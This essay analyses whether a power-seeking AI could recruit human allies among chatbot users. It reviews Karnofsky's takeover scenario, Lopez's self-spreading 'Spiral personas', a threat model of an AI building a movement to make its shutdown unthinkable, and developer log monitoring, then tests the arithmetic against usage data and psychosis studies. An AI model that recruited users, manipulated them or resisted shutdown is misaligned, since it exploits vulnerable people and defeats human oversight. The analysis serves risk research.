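# Could an AI find enough followers among its users? The arithmetic of small fractions and large deployments

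## The claim that a small share of users is enough

More than a billion people use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT in an ordinary week. Researchers who study the risks of AI ask what would happen if one of these systems pursued power against the wishes of the company that built it, and whether any humans would take its side. The argument for concern is that even if hardly anyone did, as seems likely, the AI could still have many followers. If 0.001% of a billion users, or one in every 100,000, took its side, that would be 10,000 people.

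The arithmetic works even if 99,999 users out of 100,000 are unmoved, so the AI does not have to be good at persuasion. Evidence about typical users therefore barely weakens the argument, which depends on the few unusual ones. A deployment (all the copies of an AI model in use, together with the people who talk to them) is now so large that even a tiny share of its users is as many people as live in a small town. A person looking for one sympathiser among 100,000 strangers would have to meet them first, whereas copies of a popular chatbot are already talking to that many people.

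### Why an AI would need anyone

An AI model has no body, runs on servers that belong to someone else, and cannot legally own a building or sign a lease. Even the agents that companies now sell rely on a person's legal standing. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that work without waiting for a prompt, can log in to websites and pay for purchases, but only through the user's accounts and with the user confirming every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). To act outside its developer's control, an AI would need a person to sign legal documents for it.

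A few people could meet that need. The argument is most plausible when the help is small and specific, such as one signature on a lease. It is less plausible for a task like changing the mind of a whole electorate, which is hard and perhaps impossible.

An AI could pay people for such help instead of relying on loyalty. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes Rentahuman.ai, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks and pay them in stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency with a steady price. The founder claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours, but The Decoder suspected that the site was a joke, and sign-ups don't show how many jobs were completed. Still, an AI with money could get errands done by people who don't believe in it. Loyalty would matter once an employer or the police started asking questions, because people working only for money would be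 less likely to keep going.

### Who has argued along these lines

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case that AIs would want human help. In his 2022 Cold Takes blog essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes for the sake of argument that AIs with roughly human skills have decided to work together against humanity, and asks whether they could win. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, so the AIs would not lack labour. They would be vulnerable, though, because most of their servers would be in a few places that humans could attack or switch off.

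The AIs would therefore want servers out of reach. Karnofsky writes that they "might recruit human allies" to rent property and servers for them, and he imagines the AIs winning these allies by deception, threats, or sincere promises of good treatment later. He lists this as one route among several. His essay supports the premise that a bodiless AI has a use for people, but he does not say how many allies it would take or what fraction of chatbot users would agree.

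Karnofsky came closer to the question of users in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, after he had joined the AI company Anthropic. He calls mass persuasion an overrated risk. He argues that political campaigns spend enormous sums trying to move votes and achieve very little, and he sees no sign that a million extra persuasion experts would change that. He is frightened instead by the relationship that a user forms with an AI companion over time, and asks what happens if "1% or 10% of the population" has a companion to which they are totally loyal.

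Those shares are a thousand and ten thousand times larger than one in 100,000. Karnofsky is worried about a future in which devotion to an AI has become common, rather than about a very small share of today's users. His host, Rob Wiblin, still found it hard to imagine people getting that absorbed in an AI companion, and he supposed that any help it obtained would come through fairly innocuous requests. Karnofsky answered that people care more about their relationships than about their beliefs, and that they have done violent and absurd things when their friends believed in those things. They have, but in groups of human friends who reinforce each other, and it is disputed whether a single chatbot can have the same influence.

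Karnofsky also makes a point on the other side in the same interview, though in a different context. He thinks that in many ways the best strategy for an AI that wanted power would be to do nothing but stay helpful and honest, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. If he is right, an AI patient enough to plan a takeover might see little reason to approach users, since any of them could report it.

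The second writer, Adele Lopez, started from observation. Her *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot characters, which she calls Spiral personas, that claim to have awakened, talk of spirals and recursion, and ask their users to spread the message. The darkest of her several readings, under the heading "As Foe", is a deliberate takeover attempt by an AI that knows it lacks the ability to succeed. Such an AI would gather a cult following and lay the groundwork for a more capable successor.

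Lopez's best guess is instead that the behaviour mostly emerged without a plan, through characters that are not themselves malicious. One commenter under her post questioned the word "parasitic", arguing that users who believe they are helping a sentient being in distress are acting out of misguided altruism, not under some mysterious influence. Lopez replied that the users' motives may well be good, but that this does not settle what the personas are doing to them. Their disagreement matters less than it might seem for counting an AI's allies, because people who act for an AI out of kindness are still acting for it.

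A footnote to the post makes a similar calculation. Lopez takes 190 million daily ChatGPT users, assumes that each starts one new chat a day and that 65% of the chats use the model GPT-4o, and gets about 15.8 billion GPT-4o chats over 128 days. Even 0.01% of that, she notes, is 1.58 million. But she was estimating how much moral weight the chatbot characters might carry, not how many humans would follow them. Because a tiny percentage of a large number can easily be alarming, this kind of calculation can be used to support almost any conclusion, and the hard part is justifying the percentage.

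The forum post *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* goes furthest. It imagines an AI that cannot seize power by force or copy itself elsewhere, so it builds a mass movement until much of the public finds switching it off unthinkable. The scenario assumes that 25 to 30 percent of people switch readily to fanatical new beliefs. The post attributes this figure to the lessons of history but offers no data, and it labels the whole scenario "very uncertain". It also acknowledges that the scenario depends on AI progress stalling for a long time at a middling level and on one AI being far ahead of the rest.

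*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, the post that covers building a following in the most detail, contradicts the claim that a small one is enough. In its scenario, a band of superfans fails on its own because the rest of society can discredit them, so the AI has to win over the middle class and the institutions as well. The post differs from Karnofsky's essay because the two have different uses for followers in mind. A few people can rent a building, but making a shutdown politically impossible takes millions. For that purpose, 10,000 devotees might even turn everyone else against the cause.

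None of these writers argues from the arithmetic alone. Karnofsky gives a reason why an AI would want people, Lopez offers a glimpse of what a following might look like, and the Memetic Cocoon post tells a story about what a very large one could achieve. The small-share claim combines elements of all three with the size of the user base.

### How many users there are

Mediasat reported in December 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that more than 100 million people pay for it. Three years earlier it had about 100 million weekly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, an October 2026 comparison of the main services. Any fixed fraction of ChatGPT's users is therefore about twelve times as many people as it was then, even if neither the users nor the model changed.

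A weekly user is someone who used the service at least once in a given week. Most rivals publish monthly counts, which are looser because someone who uses the service once a month is counted every month but in only one week out of four. The table shows what one in 100,000 users would be for each service. The ChatGPT figure comes from Mediasat and the others from The News in Data.

| Service | Users | What the figure counts | One in 100,000 |
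|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | over 1.2 billion | weekly, company figure, December 2026 | 12,000 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | monthly, company figure, May 2025 | 10,000 |
| Gemini (Google) | 900 million | monthly, company figure, May 2026 | 9,000 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | about 245 million | monthly, outside estimate, May 2026 | 2,450 |
| Grok (xAI) | 117 million | monthly, company filing, March 2026 | 1,170 |

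These rows do not add up to a total, because many people use more than one service. The figures are also less certain than they look. The News in Data points out that Sensor Tower, an analytics firm that applies one method to every app, put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in the same month that Google announced 900 million. The gap is wider for Claude. Mediasat notes that Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, against the estimate of 245 million monthly users. Customers and users are presumably different things, but anyone multiplying one of these figures by a small share has to choose between them, and the choice changes the result by a factor of six.

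Even an accurate count of weekly users doesn't distinguish light users from heavy ones. Someone who asked ChatGPT to convert a recipe on Tuesday counts as one weekly user, and so does someone who talks with it for four hours every night, but only the second has had much chance to grow attached to it.

### What the 10,000 would be

Even if the fraction is right and 10,000 people respond, "respond" can mean very different things. Much of the argument's force comes from shifting from the mildest meaning to the strongest.

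A *susceptible user* is a person who, after ordinary or prolonged use, would come to believe an AI's claims about itself or feel loyal to it. The definition concerns only the user's state of mind, so a man who has concluded that his chatbot is conscious is a susceptible user even if he tells nobody and changes nothing in his life.

A *follower* is a susceptible user who acts on the belief or the loyalty. Small acts count, such as posting the chatbot's poems on a forum or signing a petition.

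A *useful ally* is a follower who is willing to make real sacrifices, has a skill or resource that the AI lacks, and stays reliable. Someone who would put a lease in their own name, make the payments for a year and keep it secret would qualify. A data centre engineer who was willing to lose her job might also qualify. Someone who posts many times a day about machines awakening probably would not, even if they were sincere.

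The scenario in Karnofsky's essay requires useful allies. The usual evidence, such as surveys about whether chatbots are conscious or screenshots of devoted users, concerns the two weaker groups. If one in 100,000 of a billion users is susceptible, there are 10,000 susceptible users. Estimating how many of them would become allies requires multiplying by further fractions, each smaller than one and none well known.

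### What critics reply

Critics of the argument raise three objections, and each bears on a different part of the step from users to allies.

One objection is *selection for instability*. Critics say that the people an AI could win over most easily are disproportionately people in crisis, who make poor allies.

The followers would also need to have what the AI lacks. An AI model can already write, code and plan, but it lacks access, money, legal standing and physical competence. There is no particular reason to expect people who fall for a chatbot to have these.

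The last is *correlated visibility*. Copies of one model behave alike, and one developer logs their conversations, so if it finds a single case of recruiting, it knows what to search for in the others. When a human recruiter fails with one person, that failure doesn't expose all his other attempts.

Nobody has documented a deployed model running a deliberate campaign to recruit its users, so the evidence has to be indirect. It comes from people who grew attached to models that, as far as anyone can tell, were not trying to recruit them, and from human organisations that were trying to recruit people. This evidence could understate or overstate how well a deliberate campaign would work. A model that set out to find allies might choose them far better than one that gained a following by accident, but it would also have to approach them in conversations that its developer can read.

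## How the multiplication works and where it misleads

Written out with all the fractions that separate a user from a useful ally, the estimate is a chain:

useful allies = users × share susceptible × share who act at real cost × share with a needed skill × share still reliable months later

Each fraction applies only to the people still left at that point in the chain.

- The share susceptible is a fraction of all users.
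- The share who act at real cost is the fraction of susceptible users who would risk money, a job or legal trouble. This is stricter than being a follower.
- The share with a needed skill is the fraction of those willing people who have an ability, a resource or a kind of access that the AI lacks.
- The share still reliable is the fraction of willing and skilled people who would still be helping some months later.

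When the fractions are defined this way, multiplying them is exact by the chain rule of probability, whether or not the traits are related. Errors arise when someone replaces an unknown fraction with a figure for the general public, such as the share of all adults who can run a server. This substitution is tempting because there are almost no good measurements of willingness, skill and reliability among susceptible users.

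### Two worked cases

The two cases below start from a billion weekly users, which ChatGPT passed in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The fractions are illustrative guesses, and the results are not forecasts.

| Step | Low case | People left | High case | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | | 1,000,000,000 | | 1,000,000,000 |
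| Susceptible | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Would act at real cost | 1% | 1,000 | 30% | 300,000 |
| Have a needed skill | 0.2% | 2 | 1% | 3,000 |
| Still reliable months later | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1,500 |

The low case begins with 100,000 susceptible people, ten times as many as one in 100,000 would give, and still ends with a single ally. The high case ends with 1,500. Susceptibility explains a factor of 10 of the difference, while willingness (a factor of 30) and skill (a factor of 5) together explain a factor of 150. So a worried person and a relaxed one could roughly agree on how many users are susceptible and still disagree widely about the number of allies, because they differ on willingness and skill, which the usual slogan leaves out.

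The skill fraction also depends on what the AI wants done. If it only needs someone to sign a lease, perhaps half of the willing people could do that. A skill fraction of 50% gives 250 allies in the low case and 75,000 in the high one. If it needs an engineer with access to a particular data centre, 0.2% is probably far too high. An estimate that doesn't specify the task can be wrong by a factor of hundreds, even if it is right about how many users are willing to help.

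The uncertainty in the number of users matters little by comparison. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI counts login credentials, and browser cookies for people who are not logged in. A person with two accounts counts twice, and so does someone who uses both a phone and a laptop without logging in. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people that represents, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out. If a third of those users were duplicates, the number of allies would fall by a third, whereas the willingness fraction alone could change it thirtyfold.

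Researchers have measured a chain like this one for spam. For *Spamalytics*, a 2008 study, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that sends junk email) and followed messages from sending to sale. In their test with a fake online pharmacy, almost 350 million emails led to 28 sales, according to a passage quoted in SitePoint's *Spam ROI*. That is one sale per 12.5 million emails. Someone who assumed beforehand that one in 100,000 recipients would buy something would have predicted 3,500 sales, 125 times the actual number.

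People choose to talk to a chatbot, sometimes for hours, so there is no reason to expect them to respond to it at the same rate as they do to unwanted email. The study still shows that an assumption that sounds cautious can be far too high, as one in 100,000 was for spam.

### What uncertainty does to a product

Multiplying single best guesses gives a single answer, which hides how uncertain that answer is. The standard example is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. There are so many stars that even a small chance per star seems to guarantee that other civilisations exist, so it looks like a paradox that nobody has seen them. The small-share argument has the same form, with users in place of stars.

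Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show that the paradox comes from treating guesses as if they were certain. In their toy example, the chance that a star is inhabited is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 inhabited stars on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than one in 10^43. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. A few low draws can make the product tiny, but the average is still 100 because other trials have high draws and produce many more inhabited stars.

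With more realistic ranges, Sandberg and colleagues get a mean of 27 million civilisations per galaxy and a median of 0.32. The mean is so much higher because of a small chance that the galaxy is very crowded.

The fractions in the chain of allies are much less uncertain than the origin of life, for which the same paper allows 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). But even mild uncertainty in the fractions has a large effect on their product. Suppose that each of the four fractions is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. Each fraction then has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 3.2 of its middle guess. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the product has a variance of 4 × 0.5² = 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

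The mean of a lognormal quantity is e^(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. If that standard deviation is one order of magnitude, σ is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the mean is about 14 times the median.

A simpler case shows why the mean is so high. If a number is equally likely to be ten times the guess or a tenth of it, its average is (10 + 0.1) / 2, or about five times the guess, because an overshoot adds far more than an undershoot subtracts.

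The midpoint between the two worked cases, on a logarithmic scale, is about 39 allies. With the uncertainty just described around that midpoint, the expected number is about 550, although the chance of there being at least that many is only about one in eight. There is a 6% chance that the figure is below one, and the same chance that it is above 1,500. These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, but they show that two people with identical beliefs could give answers fourteen times apart if one reports the median and the other the mean. The gap is this large because, although the mean of each fraction is only a little less than double its median, the four ratios multiply to about 14.

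Which of the two to use depends on the worry. If every additional ally adds about the same amount of danger, the average is the right number. If a handful is enough, as it might be for Karnofsky's scenario of rented servers, the right number is the chance of getting at least a handful, and the small chance of thousands adds little to that. The single ally in the low case is an average, and if users respond independently, an average of one leaves a 37% chance of no allies.

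The lognormal is a rough fit here because a share can't exceed 100%, yet a lognormal with a median of 50% puts more than a quarter of its probability above 100%. Fixing the reliability fraction at 50% and leaving the other three uncertain lowers the ratio of mean to median from 14 to about 7.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and it errs in the other direction. A person who underestimates how attached people become to chatbots will probably underestimate both the share who are susceptible and the share who would make sacrifices. A correlation of just 0.2 between every pair of errors would raise the ratio from 14 to about 70. Sandberg and colleagues found only a modest effect when they tested correlated factors, but those factors were physical, such as gamma-ray bursts, and no single factor affects every term of the Drake equation the way attachment to chatbots affects the estimates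 here.

### When susceptibility and skill go together or apart

Errors in the estimates can be related, and so can the traits. The table shows a million users, of whom 1,000 are susceptible and 10,000 have a skill the AI needs. Its figures are based on the assumption that the two traits are unrelated.

| Per million users | Has a needed skill | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
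| Not susceptible | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

One percent of all users have the skill, so if the skill is unrelated to susceptibility, we would expect 10 of the 1,000 susceptible users to have it. The number might be 2 if people with the skill tend to be harder to win over, or 30 if they are drawn to AI in the first place. The total number of people with each trait could be the same in all these cases, and those totals are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 1,000 people having both traits.

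For a billion users, that is 2,000, 10,000 or 30,000 people, before subtracting those who are unwilling or unreliable. Multiplying the population averages always gives 10,000, which is too high when people with one trait are less likely to have the others and too low when they are more likely to. If 1% of all users have the skill, the high worked case assumes that willing followers are as likely as anyone else to have it, and the low case assumes that they are a fifth as likely.

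The history of scams gives some reason to doubt that gullible people are unskilled. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, describes Ottenheimer's analysis of the language of emails in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for help with moving it. Ottenheimer found that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. This shows that professionals can fall for a very implausible email, but not that they are more gullible than other people. A scam needs victims with money, so people without any are missing from the record, however readily they would have believed the story.

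### Looking for rare people

Even if the allies exist, they are scattered among a billion users, and anyone looking for them would have to tell them apart from everyone else. Identifying people with a rare trait is much harder than most people expect.

Suppose one person in 10,000 has a trait, and a test for it flags 99% of the people who have it and clears 99% of the people who don't. Among a million people, 100 have the trait, and the test flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. So even though the test is good, it wrongly flags about 100 people for each one it correctly flags, because people without the trait far outnumber those with it.

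In the low case, one person in 10,000 is susceptible, but only one in a billion is a useful ally. The same test would produce about ten million false positives for each useful ally in that case, and about 6,700 in the high case, where useful allies are 1.5 in a million. A developer that searches its logs for a rare kind of conversation has the same problem with false positives.

False positives matter only if they cost something. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a Microsoft Research paper, Herley (2012) calculates that cost for a scammer. Sending the first email is nearly free, but each person who replies takes hours of correspondence, and most back out before sending money. Suppose pursuing a person costs C and a success brings a net gain of G. Pursuing everyone is then profitable only if the share of viable targets is larger than C / (G + C). If 1% of people are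 viable, the net gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. If one in 10,000 is viable, it has to be more than 9,999 times that cost.

A scammer who can't pursue everybody has to be more selective the rarer his targets are. When they are rare, he pursues only the near-certainties and passes over most of the people who would have paid. Herley shows that a tenfold drop in the density of victims can therefore cause a thousandfold drop in the number the scammer finds.

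In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100,000 is viable, a success is worth 100 times the cost of an attempt, and the scammer can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. Among 200 million users there are 2,000 viable ones, and Herley puts the number worth pursuing at 80. The 80 looks like a slip, since his curves imply about 4 people for this scammer and about 70 for one who is right 95% of the time. On any of these figures, the scammer leaves at least 96% of the viable people alone.

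Better judgement would help a scammer, but he could only learn it from many successes, which are rare by assumption. Herley calls this a Catch-22. The problem is worse for somebody who wants several different kinds of people. When Herley splits one pool of targets into 20 small ones, each open to a different attack, the share that a scammer can profitably reach falls from 34% to about 2%. An AI that needed a tenant, an engineer and a courier would be searching for three rare kinds of people.

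Herley argues that scammers mention Nigeria to get people to sort themselves. By 2012 nearly everyone had heard of the Nigerian prince scam, so an email that mentioned Nigeria put off anyone who would have seen through the scam later. The few who still answered were the most promising victims. A more believable email would have brought more replies but less profit.

Chatbot users can also sort themselves, by bringing up the AI's inner life and continuing to come back to it. But this sorts them only by the trait that makes them respond. Gullible people answer the Nigerian email, but the scammer also needs them to have money. Similarly, people who come forward out of devotion to an AI would include many susceptible users, but the number of engineers among them would depend on whether susceptibility and skill are correlated.

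Language models have since changed the economics of scams. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argue that the limit on scams was the human labour of persuading people, and that a model can do this labour for hundreds or thousands of people at once. A scammer with such a model can tolerate false positives, so he no longer needs a ridiculous opening to put off sceptics. He can use a believable one, which more people will fall for.

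Their argument fits Herley's model, which makes an exception for attacks that cost nothing. If the cost per attack, C, is zero, attacking everyone is profitable as long as there are any viable targets. Herley gives spam as the nearest example. A chatbot already talking to its users seems to be in this position, since writing an extra paragraph takes almost no additional compute.

But Herley also assumes that an internet scammer runs almost no risk of arrest, so he loses little except labour on a false positive. For an AI, labour would matter little and the main risk would be exposure. A user who didn't respond might report the conversation, and if one report could end the whole attempt, a false positive would again be very damaging. The argument that an AI could easily search for followers therefore depends on how likely developers are to notice the attempt.

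### This week's number and this year's

The chain starts from weekly users, so it gives the number of people susceptible in one week. The number susceptible at some point during a year is larger, by an amount that depends on how long susceptibility lasts.

Suppose that 100,000 users are susceptible in every week of the year. If they are always the same people, the total for the year is also 100,000. If each of them recovers within a week and somebody new takes their place, the total is 5.2 million. With a steady weekly count and no relapses, the yearly total is the weekly count times (1 + 51/D), where D is the average number of weeks that the state lasts. An average of three months gives about 490,000 people. Changing the period from a week to a year can therefore make the figure about five or fifty times larger without any new information about users.

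The two counts also contain different kinds of people. Suppose that every week 100 users fall for a chatbot for one week and another 100 fall for it for 50 weeks. After a year, any single week will include 100 short-term believers and 5,000 long-term ones. Long-term believers then make up about 98% of that week's sample, although they are only half of those who ever start. A reliability fraction taken from such a sample is therefore too high for people who have only just become susceptible, and multiplying it by a whole year's count overestimates the number of allies.

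The users also change over the year. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a 2026 study of conversation logs from Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot, found many users who were active on only a few days and a long tail of frequent ones. The study doesn't deal with loyalty to chatbots, but this pattern means that frequent users make up a larger share of a week's users than of a year's, because someone who uses the service twice a year is missing from most weeks. If people become susceptible only through heavy use, multiplying the weekly share of susceptible users by everyone who used the service that year would overstate the number of susceptible users.

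The right count depends on what the AI would need people to do. A group working together would have to be loyal at the same time, so the weekly count is the right place to start. If the AI needed only a single signature, anyone whose loyalty lasted long enough to sign would do, and the yearly count would be closer.

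## Usage data, surveys and experiments: how rare is susceptibility?

Nobody has counted the users who would side with an AI. But there is more evidence about the share who are susceptible than about the other fractions in the chain, because AI companies can search their logs for signs of devotion or delusion and sometimes publish the results. Psychiatrists have also looked for patients whose psychosis involves a chatbot, and social scientists have tested how far a chatbot can change people's minds.

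### Attachment and delusion in ChatGPT's logs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures. It estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy, often with grandiose beliefs), and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, so these shares came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some users belong to both groups, so adding the two numbers would overcount them.

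The attachment figure is closer to the number needed for the chain. OpenAI looked for people who seemed attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Some may well be loyal to the chatbot, but others may be lonely people who have never thought it wants anything. The figure also leaves out anyone who is convinced that ChatGPT is conscious but still sees friends and goes to work.

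OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, reviewed its definitions with outside clinicians, and then estimated how common such conversations are in ChatGPT's traffic. It warns that they are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. The post doesn't give the error rate. If the system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%.

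The post also reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of these estimates, because the clinicians weren't deciding which users were psychotic or too attached. But since they disagreed on about a quarter of the replies, they would probably disagree about borderline users too.

Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, as cautioning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. That is a reason to suspect the figures are low, although OpenAI could have published nothing. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the companies' deliberate secrecy for much of what the public doesn't know about this. The estimates are also more than a year old, and OpenAI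 has since retired GPT-4o and trained newer models to discourage this kind of reliance, so today's rates could be quite different.

How rare susceptibility is depends a lot on how one defines it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship, and an estimated 8% of British adults used it for "emotional purposes" every week. That 8% is about 50 times OpenAI's 0.15%. The comparison is rough because the populations differ, but clearly many people turn to chatbots for comfort and far fewer have an attachment that looks unhealthy. Loyalty to an AI could begin at any level of attachment between those two.

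### How often users act on what a chatbot tells them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, also looks at what users did. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment", meaning that a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. The models rated the potential for each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe.

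The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, where Claude confirmed a delusion or made information up. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two problems were rarer, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

The researchers also rated how attached users were to Claude and how far they treated it as an authority. These ratings are more relevant to finding followers. A severely attached user might say they no longer know who they are without the AI, and a user at the top of the authority scale submits completely to its wisdom. Each of these levels occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

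About 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had taken real-world action over a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. These users were following Claude's advice in their own affairs, which is very different from acting for Claude's benefit.

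Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs that disempowerment had actually occurred were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or deferred to it. This suggests devoted users are more likely than others to act on what a chatbot tells them, so an estimate of the next fraction in the chain based on the average user would be too low for them.

Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actual harm a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't return to tell it. The classifier is another source of error. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". The narrow error margins therefore understate the uncertainty in the rates for severe cases.

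Another problem is that these are shares of conversations, while the chain requires a share of people. Suppose the average user has ten conversations a week. Then 10,000 users have 100,000 conversations, and about 76 of these involve severe distortion of reality. If they come from 76 different people, 0.76% of users are affected, which is ten times the share of conversations. If each affected person has 50 such conversations, only one or two people are affected, or about 0.015% of users, which is about a fifth of the share of conversations.

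The overall rate also depends on what people talk about. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot used mainly for companionship would probably have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

### Comparison with ordinary psychosis

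For *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, surveyed his readers to estimate the rate of AI psychosis. He didn't tell them the subject beforehand, so that people who had seen a case wouldn't be more likely to respond. He asked whether they or anyone among their families, co-workers and 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis, which he described as seeming to lose touch with reality after talking to chatbots too much.

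He received 4,156 responses, which reported 77 cases. If each reader was close to about 150 people, that is 77 cases among 623,400 people, or about one in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

Alexander tested whether people can survey their acquaintances in their heads like this by asking how many of the same people were identical twins or were named Michael. The answers came close to the known rates (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels). This supports the assumed figure of 150 people, but it gives less support to the count of cases, because people who know their friends' names may not know about their delusions. His readers are also richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people, and he couldn't tell whether that would raise or lower the result.

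Of the 66 cases that readers described clearly enough to classify, he set aside six that didn't seem psychotic, such as people who treated an AI as a romantic partner. Of the other 60 people, 19 had already had a psychotic illness and 19 had a known risk factor, such as drug use. Sixteen had merely picked up odd ideas, and six had become fully psychotic with no known history of problems. Those six were a tenth of the 60, so he put the strict rate at one in 100,000 people a year. With only six cases, the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

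The people he worried about least are the most relevant to a count of potential followers. The 16 with odd ideas include people who believed the AI had "awoken" and was really talking to them, but who otherwise remained mostly normal. If all 16 counted, the rate would be about one in 30,000, but some had only become mathematical cranks or crystal enthusiasts. People with AI partners might be the most loyal of all, but he left them out because they weren't ill.

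A person can also have a delusion that involves a chatbot without believing anything special about the chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm from people who chose to respond to a survey. Of these, 102 involved delusions, and the most common theme, that the AI was conscious, appeared in only 47. A count of AI psychosis therefore misses many susceptible people and includes many who aren't susceptible.

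In the more recent *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the hospital notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, which is 0.013%, or one in 7,700.

That is almost the same as Alexander's one in 8,000, but probably by coincidence. Psychiatric patients should be at much higher risk than a blogger's friends and relatives, and the hospital's records cover more than three years. Either his loose estimate is too high, or most cases never reach a doctor's notes, or both. Bergson and colleagues say their result converges with OpenAI's estimates, but theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over several years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week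 and of messages. In October 2026 Bergson and colleagues were still using OpenAI's figures from a year earlier, so the company has probably not published an update.

Psychosis was common long before chatbots. Roughly 27 in every 100,000 people first develop a psychotic disorder each year, and some estimates are nearly twice as high. Between 1.5% and 3.5% of people have one at some point in their lives. A billion users would include 15 to 35 million people who have had or will have such a disorder, compared with the 700,000 a week implied by OpenAI's rate. Many of those 700,000 would presumably be ill even if they didn't use ChatGPT. Alexander's strict estimate of one in 100,000 is about 4% of the normal rate of new cases, and an increase of that size would be hard to notice in national statistics.

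The table puts the rates side by side. The last column scales each to a billion users or, for Anthropic's study, a billion conversations.

| Source | Trait or event | Rate | In a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of users in a week | 1,500,000 users |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users in a week | 700,000 users |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential for distorting reality | 0.076% of conversations | 760,000 conversations |
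| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user took on a distorted view | 0.048% of conversations | 480,000 conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% of conversations | 180,000 conversations |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI psychosis, loosely defined | 1 in 10,000 people a year | 100,000 people a year |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI psychosis with no earlier risk factor | 1 in 100,000 people a year | 10,000 people a year |
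| Bergson and colleagues | AI psychosis in medical notes | 0.013% of psychiatric patients, over 40 months | none, as patients are not typical users |
| General estimate | First psychotic disorder from any cause | 27 in 100,000 people a year | 270,000 people a year |

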